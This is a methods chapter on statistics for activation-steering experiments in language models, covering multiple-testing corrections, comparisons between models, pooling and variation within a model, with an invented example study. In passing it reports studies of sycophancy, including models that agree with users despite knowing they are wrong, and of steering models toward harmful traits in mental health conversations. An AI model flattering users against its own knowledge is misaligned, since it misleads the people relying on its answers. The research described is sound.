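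Luo and colleagues ran positive controls to show that a steering vector can pass their test. A vector that makes a model continue English text in French passed all six comparisons in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 512 items and 999 null vectors per family. A vector against toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. In Qwen, the French vector had an average effect of 12.5 and the toxicity vector 1.1. The controls therefore show that the test can detect a very strong vector, but its power for weaker ones remains unknown. All three passes were sensitive to a small departure from the assumptions behind the randomization.

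They calibrated the comparison of averages more finely by building vectors with a known alignment to the direction in which the sycophancy score changes fastest. They used a simpler rule here, which required a vector to exceed the 95th percentile of all three families. This rule detected an alignment of 0.20 but missed 0.15, even though vectors with an alignment of 0.15 had an average effect of 3.94, or 93% of the real vector's. When the comparison used only isotropic vectors, an alignment of about 0.07 was detectable even at the stricter 0.01 threshold.

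A vector can therefore fail to pass when it has nearly its full effect, and Luo and colleagues state that a non-pass does not show equivalence to the null vectors. To claim that a vector does no better than its controls, a team needs an equivalence margin for the difference between them, as in Xu and Sun's competing-target test.

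## How should tests across traits, mechanisms, models and tasks be corrected?

SteerCheck corrects its p-values for three comparisons, but the invented study runs 120 tests. If steering did nothing in any of them, a threshold of 0.05 would still give 120 × 0.05 = 6 significant results on average. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹²⁰, or 99.8%. A team could mistake these false positives for real effects and write a paper about them.

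A correction for multiple tests guards against this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. The cost is that real effects become easier to miss, which isn't always the cautious choice. In 40 of the 120 tests, the team hopes to see no change in a capability score. A stricter threshold makes damage harder to detect, so it makes the result that the team wants more likely. (In an equivalence test, a stricter threshold has the opposite effect, because it makes "no change" harder to claim.)

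### Two error rates

A family of tests is the set over which a team controls its errors together. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive anywhere in the family. The false discovery rate is the average share of false positives among the significant results:

false discovery rate = average of [ false positives / significant results ]

The share counts as zero when nothing is significant.

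Suppose 40 of the 120 tests are significant and the team has controlled the false discovery rate at 5%. About two of the 40 may be false positives, and nobody knows which. That is acceptable for a screen that decides which side effects to study next, but less so for a claim that someone may rely on alone, such as that a vector makes model A more sycophantic. For a short list of such claims, it is better to control the family-wise error rate. The false discovery rate also applies only to the list as a whole, so a reader who picks out the three findings about safety can't assume the same 5% for them.

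### Three corrections on five p-values

Suppose activation addition in model A gives p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.014, 0.03 and 0.2 for the five traits. Without a correction, four are significant. The table shows the threshold for each p-value under three common corrections.

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
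| 0.014 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Significant results | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Bonferroni's correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive, at or below 0.05 no matter how the tests are correlated, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

Holm's correction gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and always detects at least as many effects. The team sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose three of the five effects are truly zero. When the first of those three is tested, at most two tests have already passed, so its threshold is at most 0.05/3. The chance that any of the three p-values is that small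 is at most 3 × 0.05/3 = 0.05.

Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate. Its threshold for the k-th smallest of m p-values is 0.05 × k/m. Researchers find the largest p-value at or below its threshold, then count that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation, but not for every kind of correlation.

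With 120 tests and few real effects, Holm's method gains little over Bonferroni's, because even after five rejections its threshold has only risen from 0.05/120 to 0.05/115. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), an audit of how models treat combinations of personal attributes, compared the methods on data with planted effects. Holm flagged nearly the same cases as Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much larger share of its findings were false.

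### Correlated outcomes and ordered tests

Bonferroni's threshold allows for the worst case, in which false positives never coincide. In steering studies they often coincide, because several outcomes are scored from the same text. For example, an answer that happens to ramble may get lower ratings for both optimism and altruism.

Resampling methods estimate this correlation from the data. If steering has no effect, the labels "steered" and "unsteered" are interchangeable on each prompt, and swapping them flips the signs of all that prompt's paired differences at once. The team swaps the labels on a random set of prompts, recomputes every test statistic and records the largest. After thousands of repetitions, the 95th percentile of these maxima becomes the threshold for every test. With 120 tests, the threshold would be about 3.5 standard errors if they were independent, close to Bonferroni's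 3.53, and 1.96 if they were perfectly correlated, as for a single test.

*Fisher Random Walk* (2025) uses a similar maximum, with simulated normal draws, to test whether one language model beats another in several domains. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares eleven correction methods, including several based on resampling, with 3 to 20 groups. When confidence intervals must all hold at once, it recommends Šidák's correction for fewer than 100 items. Šidák's threshold for m tests is 1 − 0.95^(1/m), which is 0.000427 for 120 tests, compared with Bonferroni's 0.000417.

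A team can also preserve power by fixing the order of its tests in advance. It starts with the primary outcome and tests each outcome in turn at the full 0.05, stopping at the first nonsignificant result. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, because the first outcome with no true effect must pass its own 0.05 test before any later outcome is tested.

Suppose a team decides in advance to test the judge's rating first, then task choices, then non-inferiority on the benchmark, and the p-values are 0.03, 0.04 and 0.2. The rating and the choices both pass at the 0.05 level, whereas Holm's method would pass neither, because the smallest p-value is above 0.0167. But if the p-values were 0.06 for the rating and 0.001 for the choices, testing would stop at the rating, and the team could not claim an effect on choices. It should then report the interval for the choices and not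 call the result null. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, guidance from the US medicines regulator, lists this fixed-sequence method along with gatekeeping strategies, which test a group of secondary outcomes only after success on the primary ones.

### The wording of the claim

The correction depends on what the team wants to say. The invented team could make four different claims about optimism in its four models:

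| Claim | Threshold in each model |
|---|---|
| Steering works in at least one model | Corrected for four tests |
| Steering works in models A and C, which the team picked after seeing the results | Corrected for four tests |
| Steering works in every model | 0.05, and all four tests must pass |
| Steering is equivalent to no effect in every model | 0.05, and all four equivalence tests must pass |

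If steering works in none of the models, four independent tests at the 5% level have a 19% chance of supporting the claim that it works in at least one, unless they are corrected. The claim that steering works in every model needs no correction, provided every model has to pass its test. If steering doesn't work in one of the models, the claim is wrongly accepted only if that model passes too, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. The same reasoning explains why TOST needs no correction for combining two one-sided tests.

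Requiring every test to pass reduces power. If the four tests are independent and each has 80% power, all four will pass only 41% of the time. With a discordance of 0.20 and an effect of 5 points, the team needs about 1,000 prompts per model instead of 620 to have 80% power for the whole claim. To show equivalence within 5 points, it needs about 1,020 instead of 685. The required sample grows with the number of tests, so to claim that none of the 40 capability scores fell by 5 points or more, the team would need about 1,400 questions for each test instead of 495.

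Jung and colleagues tested six steering strengths, with 100 stories in each condition. At a strength of 4, adding the vector raised the share of social events by 5.85 points (95% interval 0.84 to 10.95), and subtracting it lowered the share by 5.62 points (−10.47 to −0.68). Both intervals exclude zero, but both Holm-adjusted p-values are 0.0549, so Jung and colleagues did not count this strength as a success. The results don't conflict, because the intervals are uncorrected and the p-values are corrected for two comparisons, which means the smaller raw p-value must have been about 0.027.

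But Jung and colleagues required an effect in both directions. This is an intersection–union claim, so it needs no correction for the two comparisons. Judging by the intervals, a strength of 4 would have passed without that correction. However, they did not correct across the six strengths. To claim that steering works in both directions at one or more strengths, they would have to test each strength at 0.05/6, or 0.0083. A strength of 4 would then fail again, but 16 and 32 would pass because all four of their p-values are below 0.001.

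### How wide should a family be?

Chandrahas argues for correcting across every comparison a team performed, including those it does not report. One example is a reanalysis of nine models' MMLU scores. Ranking nine models implies 36 pairwise comparisons, and after Holm's correction over all 36, three of the eight gaps between adjacently ranked models were not significant, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Such ties are common because Holm's method never gives a comparison a lower adjusted p-value than one with a smaller unadjusted p-value.

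The published accuracies imply that each of those three gaps, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o, would have been significant on its own. Someone choosing between those two models could reasonably object that the answer shouldn't depend on how many other models were in the table. A wide family also penalises thorough teams. If the invented team published each of its four models in a separate paper, each paper would have a threshold four times as lenient, although the data would be the same. With narrow families, however, a team can run 120 tests and report only the six that worked.

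Published test families are often narrower than Chandrahas recommends. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* uses one family per outcome across seven models in its main experiment. In the invented study, that rule would give three families of 40 tests each, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.00125.

Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, corrected over an even narrower family of tests. They steered three models toward several harmful traits at once and compared them with unsteered models in mental health conversations. They applied Bonferroni's correction within each pair of models, for example over the 20 turns of a conversation, but not across pairs. They had also chosen the steered versions from a search over 43 configurations. Before that search, they had dropped one trait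 for every model and another for one model because the effects were minimal. Those results were probably null or inconclusive, and a correction cannot account for them if the tests are not reported.

Medical researchers can correct for fewer tests by limiting the claims they make. According to an FDA summary of its guidance, exploratory outcomes need no correction because they generally don't support definitive conclusions. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), a paper on language models and time series, similarly applies Holm's method to ten primary comparisons and gives uncorrected intervals for the rest.

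A reasonable rule is that the family contains every test that could have supported the claim. If the invented team would have announced that steering works based on any one of its 120 tests, the family contains all 120. If the team declared beforehand that it was testing whether activation addition raises the judge's rating for optimism, the family contains four tests, one for each model.

### Shrinkage instead of correction

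A multilevel model treats the 120 true effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates its mean and its spread, τ, from all the data. It then pulls each estimate toward the mean:

shrunken estimate = mean + [ τ² / (τ² + SE²) ] × (estimate − mean)

Suppose the true effects on judge ratings have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ = 1 point, each standard error is 2 points, and the largest estimate is +6. The shrinkage factor is 0.2, so the estimate shrinks to +1.2, with an interval from about −0.6 to +3.0. With Bonferroni's correction, the team also couldn't claim an effect, but the exaggerated +6 would remain in the table. Shrinkage corrects the estimate itself and doesn't depend on a significance cutoff.

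The case for this approach is strongest when there are many similar tests, and weaker when one test differs from the others for a good reason, because the model will shrink a real exception too. τ is also hard to estimate from only a few tests, and shrinkage does not guarantee any particular family-wise error rate. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a related random-effects model, applies it to six models and 1,497 questions, and shows that the ordinary paired test is a special case. Teams can also combine the two approaches, as in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback*, which applies Holm's correction to the results of its hierarchical models.

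### The price of a correction

At Bonferroni's threshold for 120 tests, the 1.96 in the sample-size formula becomes 3.53. For a 5-point effect with a discordance of 0.20, the number of prompts grows as follows:

| Tests in the family | Prompts for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 1 | 620 |
| 5 | 920 |
| 20 | 1,180 |
| 120 | 1,510 |
| 3,432 | 2,120 |

The increase is modest for a team that plans for it. But if a team plans for one test with 620 prompts and then corrects for 120 tests, statistical power falls from 80% to about 23%.

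Losing significance after correction does not make a result null. Suppose the team observes an effect of exactly 5 points with 620 prompts. The p-value is 0.005, and the uncorrected interval runs from 1.5 to 8.5. After correction for 120 tests, the result is not significant, and the matching interval (±3.53 standard errors) runs from about −1.3 to +11.3. The result is inconclusive, and the data are more compatible with a useful effect than with no effect.

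Losing significance after correction can easily be mistaken for evidence of a null, as in *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well assistants anticipate users' needs. The paper reports 36 correlations between benchmark scores across 16 models, including six between Recovery, one of its new scores, and existing benchmarks. Of those six, three are significant without correction, three under Benjamini–Hochberg and none under Holm. The paper presents this as statistical support for its claim that Recovery adds a different signal. But with 16 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant even without correction, so at least three of the six were that large, and the data do not show that Recovery is unrelated to the other benchmarks.

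Some tests could not have been significant whatever the effect. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports three kinds of intervention in six models and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across the 18 tests. Four were not significant, including two in Qwen3-8B, where the measured rate was already 100% and could not rise.

Too few resamples can also make it impossible for any test to pass the corrected threshold, as in SteerCheck's initial screen. When Jung and colleagues tested whether activations predict story events better than the text does, one family had 1,300 tests, so Holm's first threshold was 0.000038. With 10,000 resamples per test, no p-value could fall below about 0.0001, so they treated these results as descriptive. They would have needed about 26,000 resamples per test to reach the threshold.

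### A matrix of side effects

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering toward one behaviour changes 66 others. Their 67 behaviours range from empathy to making the smallest possible change to a program. They kept only the steering vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted, which left 52 in each of two Gemma 3 models and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B.

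The full design used 96 prompts, five strengths and four answers per prompt at each strength. A judge model rated every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a line to the ratings against strength. The average of the 96 slopes gave one entry in the matrix, and a t-test on them gave its p-value. This correctly treats prompts, not answers, as the independent units.

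| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Significant under Benjamini–Hochberg | 1,124 | 1,676 | 1,562 |
| Share significant | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of a significant effect | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Median minimum detectable effect | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The effects in the table are changes in the rating over the vector's whole range of strengths. The false discovery rate suits this study because the study is mainly useful for identifying behaviours to check before someone deploys a steered model. In Gemma-3-4B, so many tests passed that the effective threshold was 0.05 × 1,124/3,432, or about 0.016, whereas Bonferroni's would have been 0.000015. Widening the family to include vectors that had failed validation raised the number of tests in this model to 4,422, but removed only three of the 952 significant effects among the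 validated behaviours.

Still, the 1,124 significant entries are not all separate discoveries, because a single pattern, in which steering makes answers more elaborate or more terse, accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. With correlation this strong, the share of false findings in any one matrix could also be well above or below its average.

Ong and colleagues set every nonsignificant entry to zero, which is harder to defend. This affects more than 5,600 entries across the three models. At median precision, the test would miss a true shift of about 0.1 one time in five, and it could miss larger shifts in less precise entries. This does little harm when the aim is to find the biggest side effects. But the paper also states that steering harmful-intent detection in Gemma-3-4B affects only 9 other behaviours, compared with 36 for initiative, and 9 is only the number that the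 test detected. An equivalence test with a declared margin would separate the behaviours that barely change from those measured too imprecisely to judge.

Ong and colleagues were more careful in testing for pairs of behaviours with opposite effects on each other. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. This claim requires both effects to be real, so they used the larger of the two one-sided p-values for each pair and applied Benjamini–Hochberg over the pairs. In the three models, 39 of 39, 89 of 90 and 46 of 53 pairs passed. They had selected these pairs using the same data, so their split of the prompts is better evidence. Between 92% and 99% of the pairs found in one half held up in the other.

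Ong and colleagues also asked whether a vector's similarity to the model's refusal direction predicts its effect on refusals. The correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, and none of the 95% intervals went above 0.19. This is strong evidence against using similarity as a safety check, which would need a clear positive correlation. But an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 failed, so they do not claim that the correlation is zero.

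### Automated searches for behaviour

The family of tests has no obvious size when a language model invents hypotheses during a search. Madras, Wang and colleagues studied such searches at Google DeepMind in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026). An agent queries a target model and reports patterns, such as dishes for which the model writes longer recipes in French than in English. Their experiments don't involve steering, but a team could use the same kind of search to look for a steering vector's side effects.

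Madras and colleagues ran two text tasks and three image tasks, then retested every reported pattern with 100 new queries. The existing search methods, which relied on the agent's judgment and did no statistical testing, had false discovery rates mostly between 0.4 and 0.95. In the text tasks, a method that asked the target model about its own behaviour reported 7.5 patterns per run, of which about one passed the retest.

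Benjamini–Hochberg isn't guaranteed to work here, because the hypotheses can be correlated in any way. Madras and colleagues therefore used e-values, which average at most 1 when there is no effect and grow as the evidence against that assumption gets stronger. They converted each p-value with

E = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. If the search allows for up to K hypotheses, the team keeps the k largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which

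k × (k-th largest E) / K ≥ 1/α

This keeps the false discovery rate at or below α under any correlation, but it can be very strict. With κ = 0.5, K = 10 and α = 0.1, a lone discovery needs a p-value of 0.000025, compared with 0.01 under Benjamini–Hochberg. Madras and colleagues used a less strict variant with the same guarantee. It lowered the false discovery rate of the existing methods to around the 0.1 target on average, although one method still had a rate of 0.29 in an image task. The number of true discoveries fell by 36%, partly because half the queries went to testing.

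Their own method, DISCO, recovers statistical power by correcting for the number of hypotheses that the agent actually tested instead of a maximum fixed in advance. To keep the guarantee, it limits what the agent can see of earlier results when the agent chooses the next hypothesis. DISCO averaged 7.1 confirmed patterns in the text tasks and 6.9 in the image tasks, compared with 4.4 and 4.1 for a similar method with a fixed maximum. The estimated false discovery rate was about 0.01 or lower for both.

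Much of the improvement over the existing methods may come from testing the hypotheses at all. Madras and colleagues also tried a version that accepted each pattern once its own e-value passed 10, without correcting for the number of patterns tested. It averaged 7.9 confirmed patterns in the text tasks and 5.9 in the image tasks, also with an estimated false discovery rate of about 0.01. However, the uncorrected version exceeded the permitted false discovery rate in a simulation where real patterns were rare. A team that expects its steering vector to have few side effects is in a situation closer to that simulation, so it needs the correction more.

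## What should be reported when steering works in some models and not in others?

Suppose the invented team's optimism vectors raise the judge's rating by 6 points in model B and by 3 points in model C. These models cost more to run than model A, so the team used only 64 prompts for each, and both standard errors are 2.5 points. The effect in B is significant (p = 0.02) and the effect in C is not (p = 0.23). These two results don't justify writing that steering works in B but not in C, because the team hasn't yet compared the two models.

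### Testing the difference

The effects differ by 3 points. The variances of independent estimates add up, so the standard error of the difference is larger than that of either effect:

z = (6 − 3) / √(2.5² + 2.5²) = 3 / 3.5 = 0.85

The difference between the steering effects in B and C has a p-value of 0.40 and a 95% interval from about −3.9 to +9.9 points, so steering might raise optimism by 10 points more in B than in C, or by 4 points less. The team can report an effect in B and an inconclusive result in C, but it has very little evidence that the two models respond differently.

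A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *the difference* (2005), describes the same mistake with effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The mistake can also occur when the p-values are far apart. A later post, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), points out that two identical experiments can easily give p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, because those results are only about 1.1 standard errors apart.

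Researchers often make this mistake, even in the main claims of their papers. Olivier, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences*, examined 200 papers whose titles claimed that some factor affects males and females differently. In 111 of them, the researchers had tested each sex separately and treated a significant result in only one sex as evidence of a difference. Only 48 papers reported a comparison between the sexes that supported the title, and another 18 reported a comparison that was not significant.

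If models B and C answered the same prompts, their effects may be correlated, because some prompts leave more room for optimism than others. The team can then subtract C's paired difference from B's on each prompt and compute the standard error from the 64 results. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would be 3.0 points instead of 3.5.

Detecting a difference between models takes more data than detecting an effect in one model. For a yes/no outcome with a discordance of 0.20, a study needs about 620 prompts to detect a 5-point effect, but about 1,250 per model to detect a 5-point difference between two effects. If the difference is 2.5 points, half the size of the effect, it needs about 5,000 per model. Most steering studies large enough to detect an effect are therefore too small to show whether it varies between models.

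Even a real difference between models may depend on the scale used to measure the effect. Suppose steering multiplies the odds of an optimistic choice by 1.5 in two models. A model that starts at 50% rises to 60%, while one that starts at 10% rises to about 14%. The increases differ by almost 6 percentage points, even though the odds ratio is the same in both models. The team should therefore report each model's unsteered score along with the effect.

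### Pooling four models

Adding models A and D gives the team four estimates:

| Model | Effect on the rating | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | +6.0 | 2.5 |
| C | +3.0 | 2.5 |
| D | −6.0 | 2.5 |

A single test can check whether all four true effects could be equal. The team gives each model a weight w = 1/SE², computes the weighted mean of the effects, and adds up the squared distances from it:

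Q = sum of w × (effect − weighted mean)²

If the true effects are equal, Q averages k − 1, where k is the number of models. Here Q is 12.6, compared with an expected 3 (p = 0.006). The effects therefore probably differ, even though this test has little power with few models.

Random-effects pooling, like the multilevel model for the 120 tests, estimates the mean of the true effects and their standard deviation, τ. The DerSimonian–Laird method, a common choice, estimates τ² as

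τ² = [Q − (k − 1)] / [sum of w − (sum of w²) / (sum of w)]

and sets it to zero if the result is negative. For the four models, τ² is 12.7, so τ is about 3.6 points. The pooled mean gives each model a weight of 1/(SE² + τ²). It comes to +0.8 points, with a standard error of 2.1.

Many papers report I² instead of τ. It is the estimated share of the variation in the results that comes from real differences between models and not from sampling noise:

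I² = [Q − (k − 1)] / Q

I² is 76% here, but it doesn't measure how large the differences between models are. If the team ran ten times as many prompts, I² would move toward 100% even if τ stayed the same. τ is more useful because it is in rating points, so readers can compare it with the margin.

The prediction interval estimates where the true effect in a new, similar model would fall. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, gives this formula in its handbook:

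pooled mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the pooled mean and t comes from a t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For the four models, t is 3.18 and the 95% prediction interval runs from about −12 to +14 points. The usual confidence interval for the mean, which uses 1.96, runs only from −3.2 to +4.9. It describes the uncertainty about the average and would keep shrinking as the team added models, however much the models differed.

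### When the average is the wrong summary

The 90% interval for the pooled mean, again with the normal multiplier, runs from −2.6 to +4.3, which is inside the 5-point margin. The team could therefore report that steering is equivalent to no effect on average. But that average would hide an estimated gain of 6 points in one model and an estimated loss of 6 in another, which matter to anyone deploying either model. Cochrane warns that quoting an average can be misleading when effects go in different directions.

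Its handbook also recommends checking the data first when results conflict. In a steering study, this includes checking the vector's sign, because a sign error can make a success look like an effect in the opposite direction. A later section describes one such error.

A pooled mean is most useful when the effects have the same sign and the question is how well a recipe works across models. Someone who plans to steer model B needs the estimate for B. Partial pooling, the shrinkage method described for the 120 tests, can improve that estimate by using information from the other models. With τ² = 12.7, B's effect shrinks from +6.0 to +4.3 and C's from +3.0 to +2.3. Model A's estimate barely changes because it is already precise.

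All of this depends on τ, and three or four models give a very poor estimate of it. Even if the team measured every effect perfectly, the 95% interval for τ would run from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate with four models, and from about 0.5 to more than 6 times the estimate with three. An estimate of zero is weak evidence that the models respond alike. If three models have equal standard errors and the true τ is as large as those errors, the method still returns exactly zero 39% of the time. Cochrane therefore recommends prediction intervals only with about five or more studies, and the interval from −12 to +14 is a rough guide at best.

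Related models make the problem worse. Three sizes of Qwen share much of their design and training data, so they may respond alike even if other models don't. A small spread among them would help predict how the next Qwen model responds, but would help much less with a Llama model. The next section covers a replication in 36 models, which can measure the spread much better.

### Three models and a verdict of equivalence

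Part of Bhandari and Wade's study on steering toward positive or negative sentiment is a real example of pooling. They tested whether steering damages a compressed model more than the original by comparing 16-bit models with versions that store each weight in 8 bits (INT8) or 4 bits (NF4).

They steered each version until it reached a set fraction, usually half, of its largest effect on sentiment, and measured how much its accuracy fell on 200 maths problems. The outcome was the compressed model's drop in accuracy minus the original's, so a positive number means that compression makes steering reduce accuracy more. They repeated this five times per condition, with new contrastive examples, prompts and maths problems each time. Their equivalence margin was 0.03, or 3 percentage points of accuracy.

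| Model | INT8 (90% interval) | NF4 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.011 (−0.039 to +0.016) | +0.014 (−0.016 to +0.043) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.012 (−0.039 to +0.063) | +0.012 (−0.055 to +0.079) |
| Mistral-7B | −0.024 (−0.070 to +0.022) | −0.080 (−0.135 to −0.024) |
| Pooled | −0.010 (−0.026 to +0.007) | −0.017 (−0.067 to +0.033) |

All six results for individual models were inconclusive, as Bhandari and Wade had expected. Their power analysis had shown that a single model had almost no chance of passing the equivalence test, so they had planned from the start to pool the results. Even Qwen's INT8 interval, the narrowest of the six, would have fit inside the margin only if the estimate had been within about 0.003 of zero.

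The pooled INT8 interval fits inside the margin, and the result was labelled equivalent. But that label depends on the multiplier used to compute the interval. The printed intervals for the three models imply a pooled standard error of 0.0100. Multiplying it by 1.645, from the normal distribution, reproduces the printed interval of −0.026 to +0.007. Using 2.92 instead, from the t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, gives an interval of about −0.039 to +0.020. This extends past the margin's lower limit of −0.03, so the result would be inconclusive.

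Bhandari and Wade used a t distribution to combine the five runs within each model. They pooled across models with the DerSimonian–Laird method but didn't specify a multiplier for that step. The normal multiplier is conventional and is the default in Cochrane's software, so using it wouldn't be a calculation error. It is appropriate if compression has the same true effect in all three models. The estimate of τ was zero, which is consistent with that assumption, but three models provide little evidence for it. For two or three studies, Cochrane advises reporting both normal and t-based intervals, because the normal ones are likely to be too narrow and the t-based ones may be too wide.

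The practical conclusion holds with either multiplier. Both intervals stay below +0.03, so the data support the one-sided claim that INT8 compression adds less than 3 points to the average performance loss from steering in these models. The multiplier affects only the other half of the equivalence claim, that compression doesn't make this loss much smaller, and few users would mind a smaller loss.

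Bhandari and Wade also call the pooled result descriptive. Their preregistered analysis was to combine 12 sets of results, one for each combination of four models and three traits, but they had collected only three of those sets.

The pooled NF4 estimate of −0.017 describes none of the three models, since Qwen and Llama are slightly above zero and Mistral is at −0.080. I² is 0.81 and τ is 0.047, more than one and a half times the margin. The 90% prediction interval runs from about −0.18 to +0.15, which is far too wide to be useful, and with three models even that width is unreliable.

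Mistral's result also has a likely explanation that the pooled estimate doesn't show. NF4 compression had already cut Mistral's accuracy from 0.54 to 0.35 before any steering, so the model had less accuracy to lose when steered. The 4-bit version of Mistral is the worst of all the versions at maths, but someone who saw only the contrast of −0.080 might conclude that it is unusually safe to steer. Bhandari and Wade therefore recommend reporting the unsteered accuracy next to every contrast.

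### Variation within a model

A single estimate for each model can hide as much variation as an average over models. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to study variation within a model in detail, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built CAA vectors for 40 datasets in a Llama 2 and a Qwen 1.5 model, and measured how steering strength changed the model's preference for the trait-showing answer to each question. In several datasets, steering shifted this preference in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions.

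Part of this variation came from the answer format. Some datasets were easier to steer when the answer showing the trait was "A", and others when it was "B", although Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when they built the vectors.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in Llama 2 with 36 datasets. They tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, and all had a positive effect on average. But steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of the test questions, and that share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses the same model and datasets, so it isn't an independent replication.

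These findings can occur even when the average effect is highly significant. If the effects on individual questions follow a normal distribution and a third of them are negative, the average effect is 0.43 standard deviations above zero. With 500 questions, that average is more than nine standard errors above zero. A paper that reported only the average and its tiny p-value would omit that steering backfired on one question in three.

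Steering studies, like compression studies, should therefore report increases and decreases separately and compare both with the changes between two unsteered runs. Tan and Braun didn't need that comparison because they used the model's internal scores for the two answers, which don't vary from run to run.

The choice of trait may matter more than the choice of model. Tan and colleagues measured how steerable the same datasets were in two models and found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the models, or 0.59 when they changed the prompts. A team that finds an effect on sycophancy in one model and no effect on altruism in another should therefore consider whether the difference in traits explains the results before attributing them to the models.

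More recent work on writing style supports this. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) steered a Qwen and a Llama model toward 36 styles. Six styles, including bullet points and a formal tone, were among the ten most steerable in both models, and another six, including rhyme and screenplay format, were among the ten least steerable in both. If the two rankings were unrelated, we would expect about three shared styles in each group.

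Some styles worked in only one model, such as emoji in Qwen and onomatopoeia in Llama. When steering failed, Qwen more often became incoherent and Llama more often ignored the style. But Subbiah and colleagues tuned the layer and strength separately for each style and model, using five questions per setting. With so few questions, an unlucky choice of setting could make a style look unsteerable in one model.

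How well steering works can vary greatly between kinds of traits. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours and had a judge score them from 0 to 100. For personality traits, steering averaged 90.8, slightly above prompting at 87.9. For imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie, steering averaged 51.4 and prompting 89.1. An overall average would make steering look moderately worse than prompting, which is wrong for both groups.

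Researchers have looked for properties of the activations that explain which traits respond to steering. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when activations with and without the trait were well separated relative to their spread. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar, consistent correlation across several model families.

Bas and Novak found no such relationship, with a correlation of −0.045 over their 50 behaviours. But the 95% interval runs from about −0.32 to +0.24, so a modest relationship is still possible. They also appear to have used the raw distance between the two groups, which may be a worse predictor than the distance divided by the spread.

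Researchers can at least test such explanations across 36 or 50 traits, but with only four models, almost any property that B has and D lacks will seem to explain the results. For this kind of analysis, Cochrane suggests at least ten studies per characteristic, and it treats explanations devised after seeing the results as hypotheses.

Labels can exaggerate differences between models, as significance does. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) classified 53 traits in two models. A trait was labeled natural if the model already showed it strongly, steerable if it was weaker but steering raised its score by at least 10 points out of 100, and intractable otherwise. Of 19 general traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen3-8B and 7 in gpt-oss-20b. This gap probably reflects a real difference, since the average gain was also about twice as large in Qwen. But for any one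 trait, gains of 9 and 11 points would produce different labels despite being almost the same. Zeng and colleagues tested other cutoffs and advise against relying on the label of any single trait.

### A results table

The invented team can now report its results for optimism, using one vector per model. It decided in advance to rate unreadable answers 0. The positive control is a system prompt with an instruction to be mildly optimistic, and the random control is the average over 20 random vectors matched in strength.

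| Model | Estimate | 95% interval | Margin | Verdict | Positive control | Random control | Unreadable answers, steered / unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | −1.5 to +2.5 | ±5 | Equivalent to no effect | +9 | 0 | 2 / 1 of 400 |
| B | +6.0 | +1.1 to +10.9 | ±5 | Effect in the intended direction | +10 | +1 | 1 / 0 of 64 |
| C | +3.0 | −1.9 to +7.9 | ±5 | Inconclusive | +8 | −1 | 0 / 0 of 64 |
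| D | −6.0 | −10.9 to −1.1 | ±5 | Effect in the opposite direction | +11 | −5 | 12 / 0 of 100 |

The control columns need a value for every model, because a control that works in one may fail in another.

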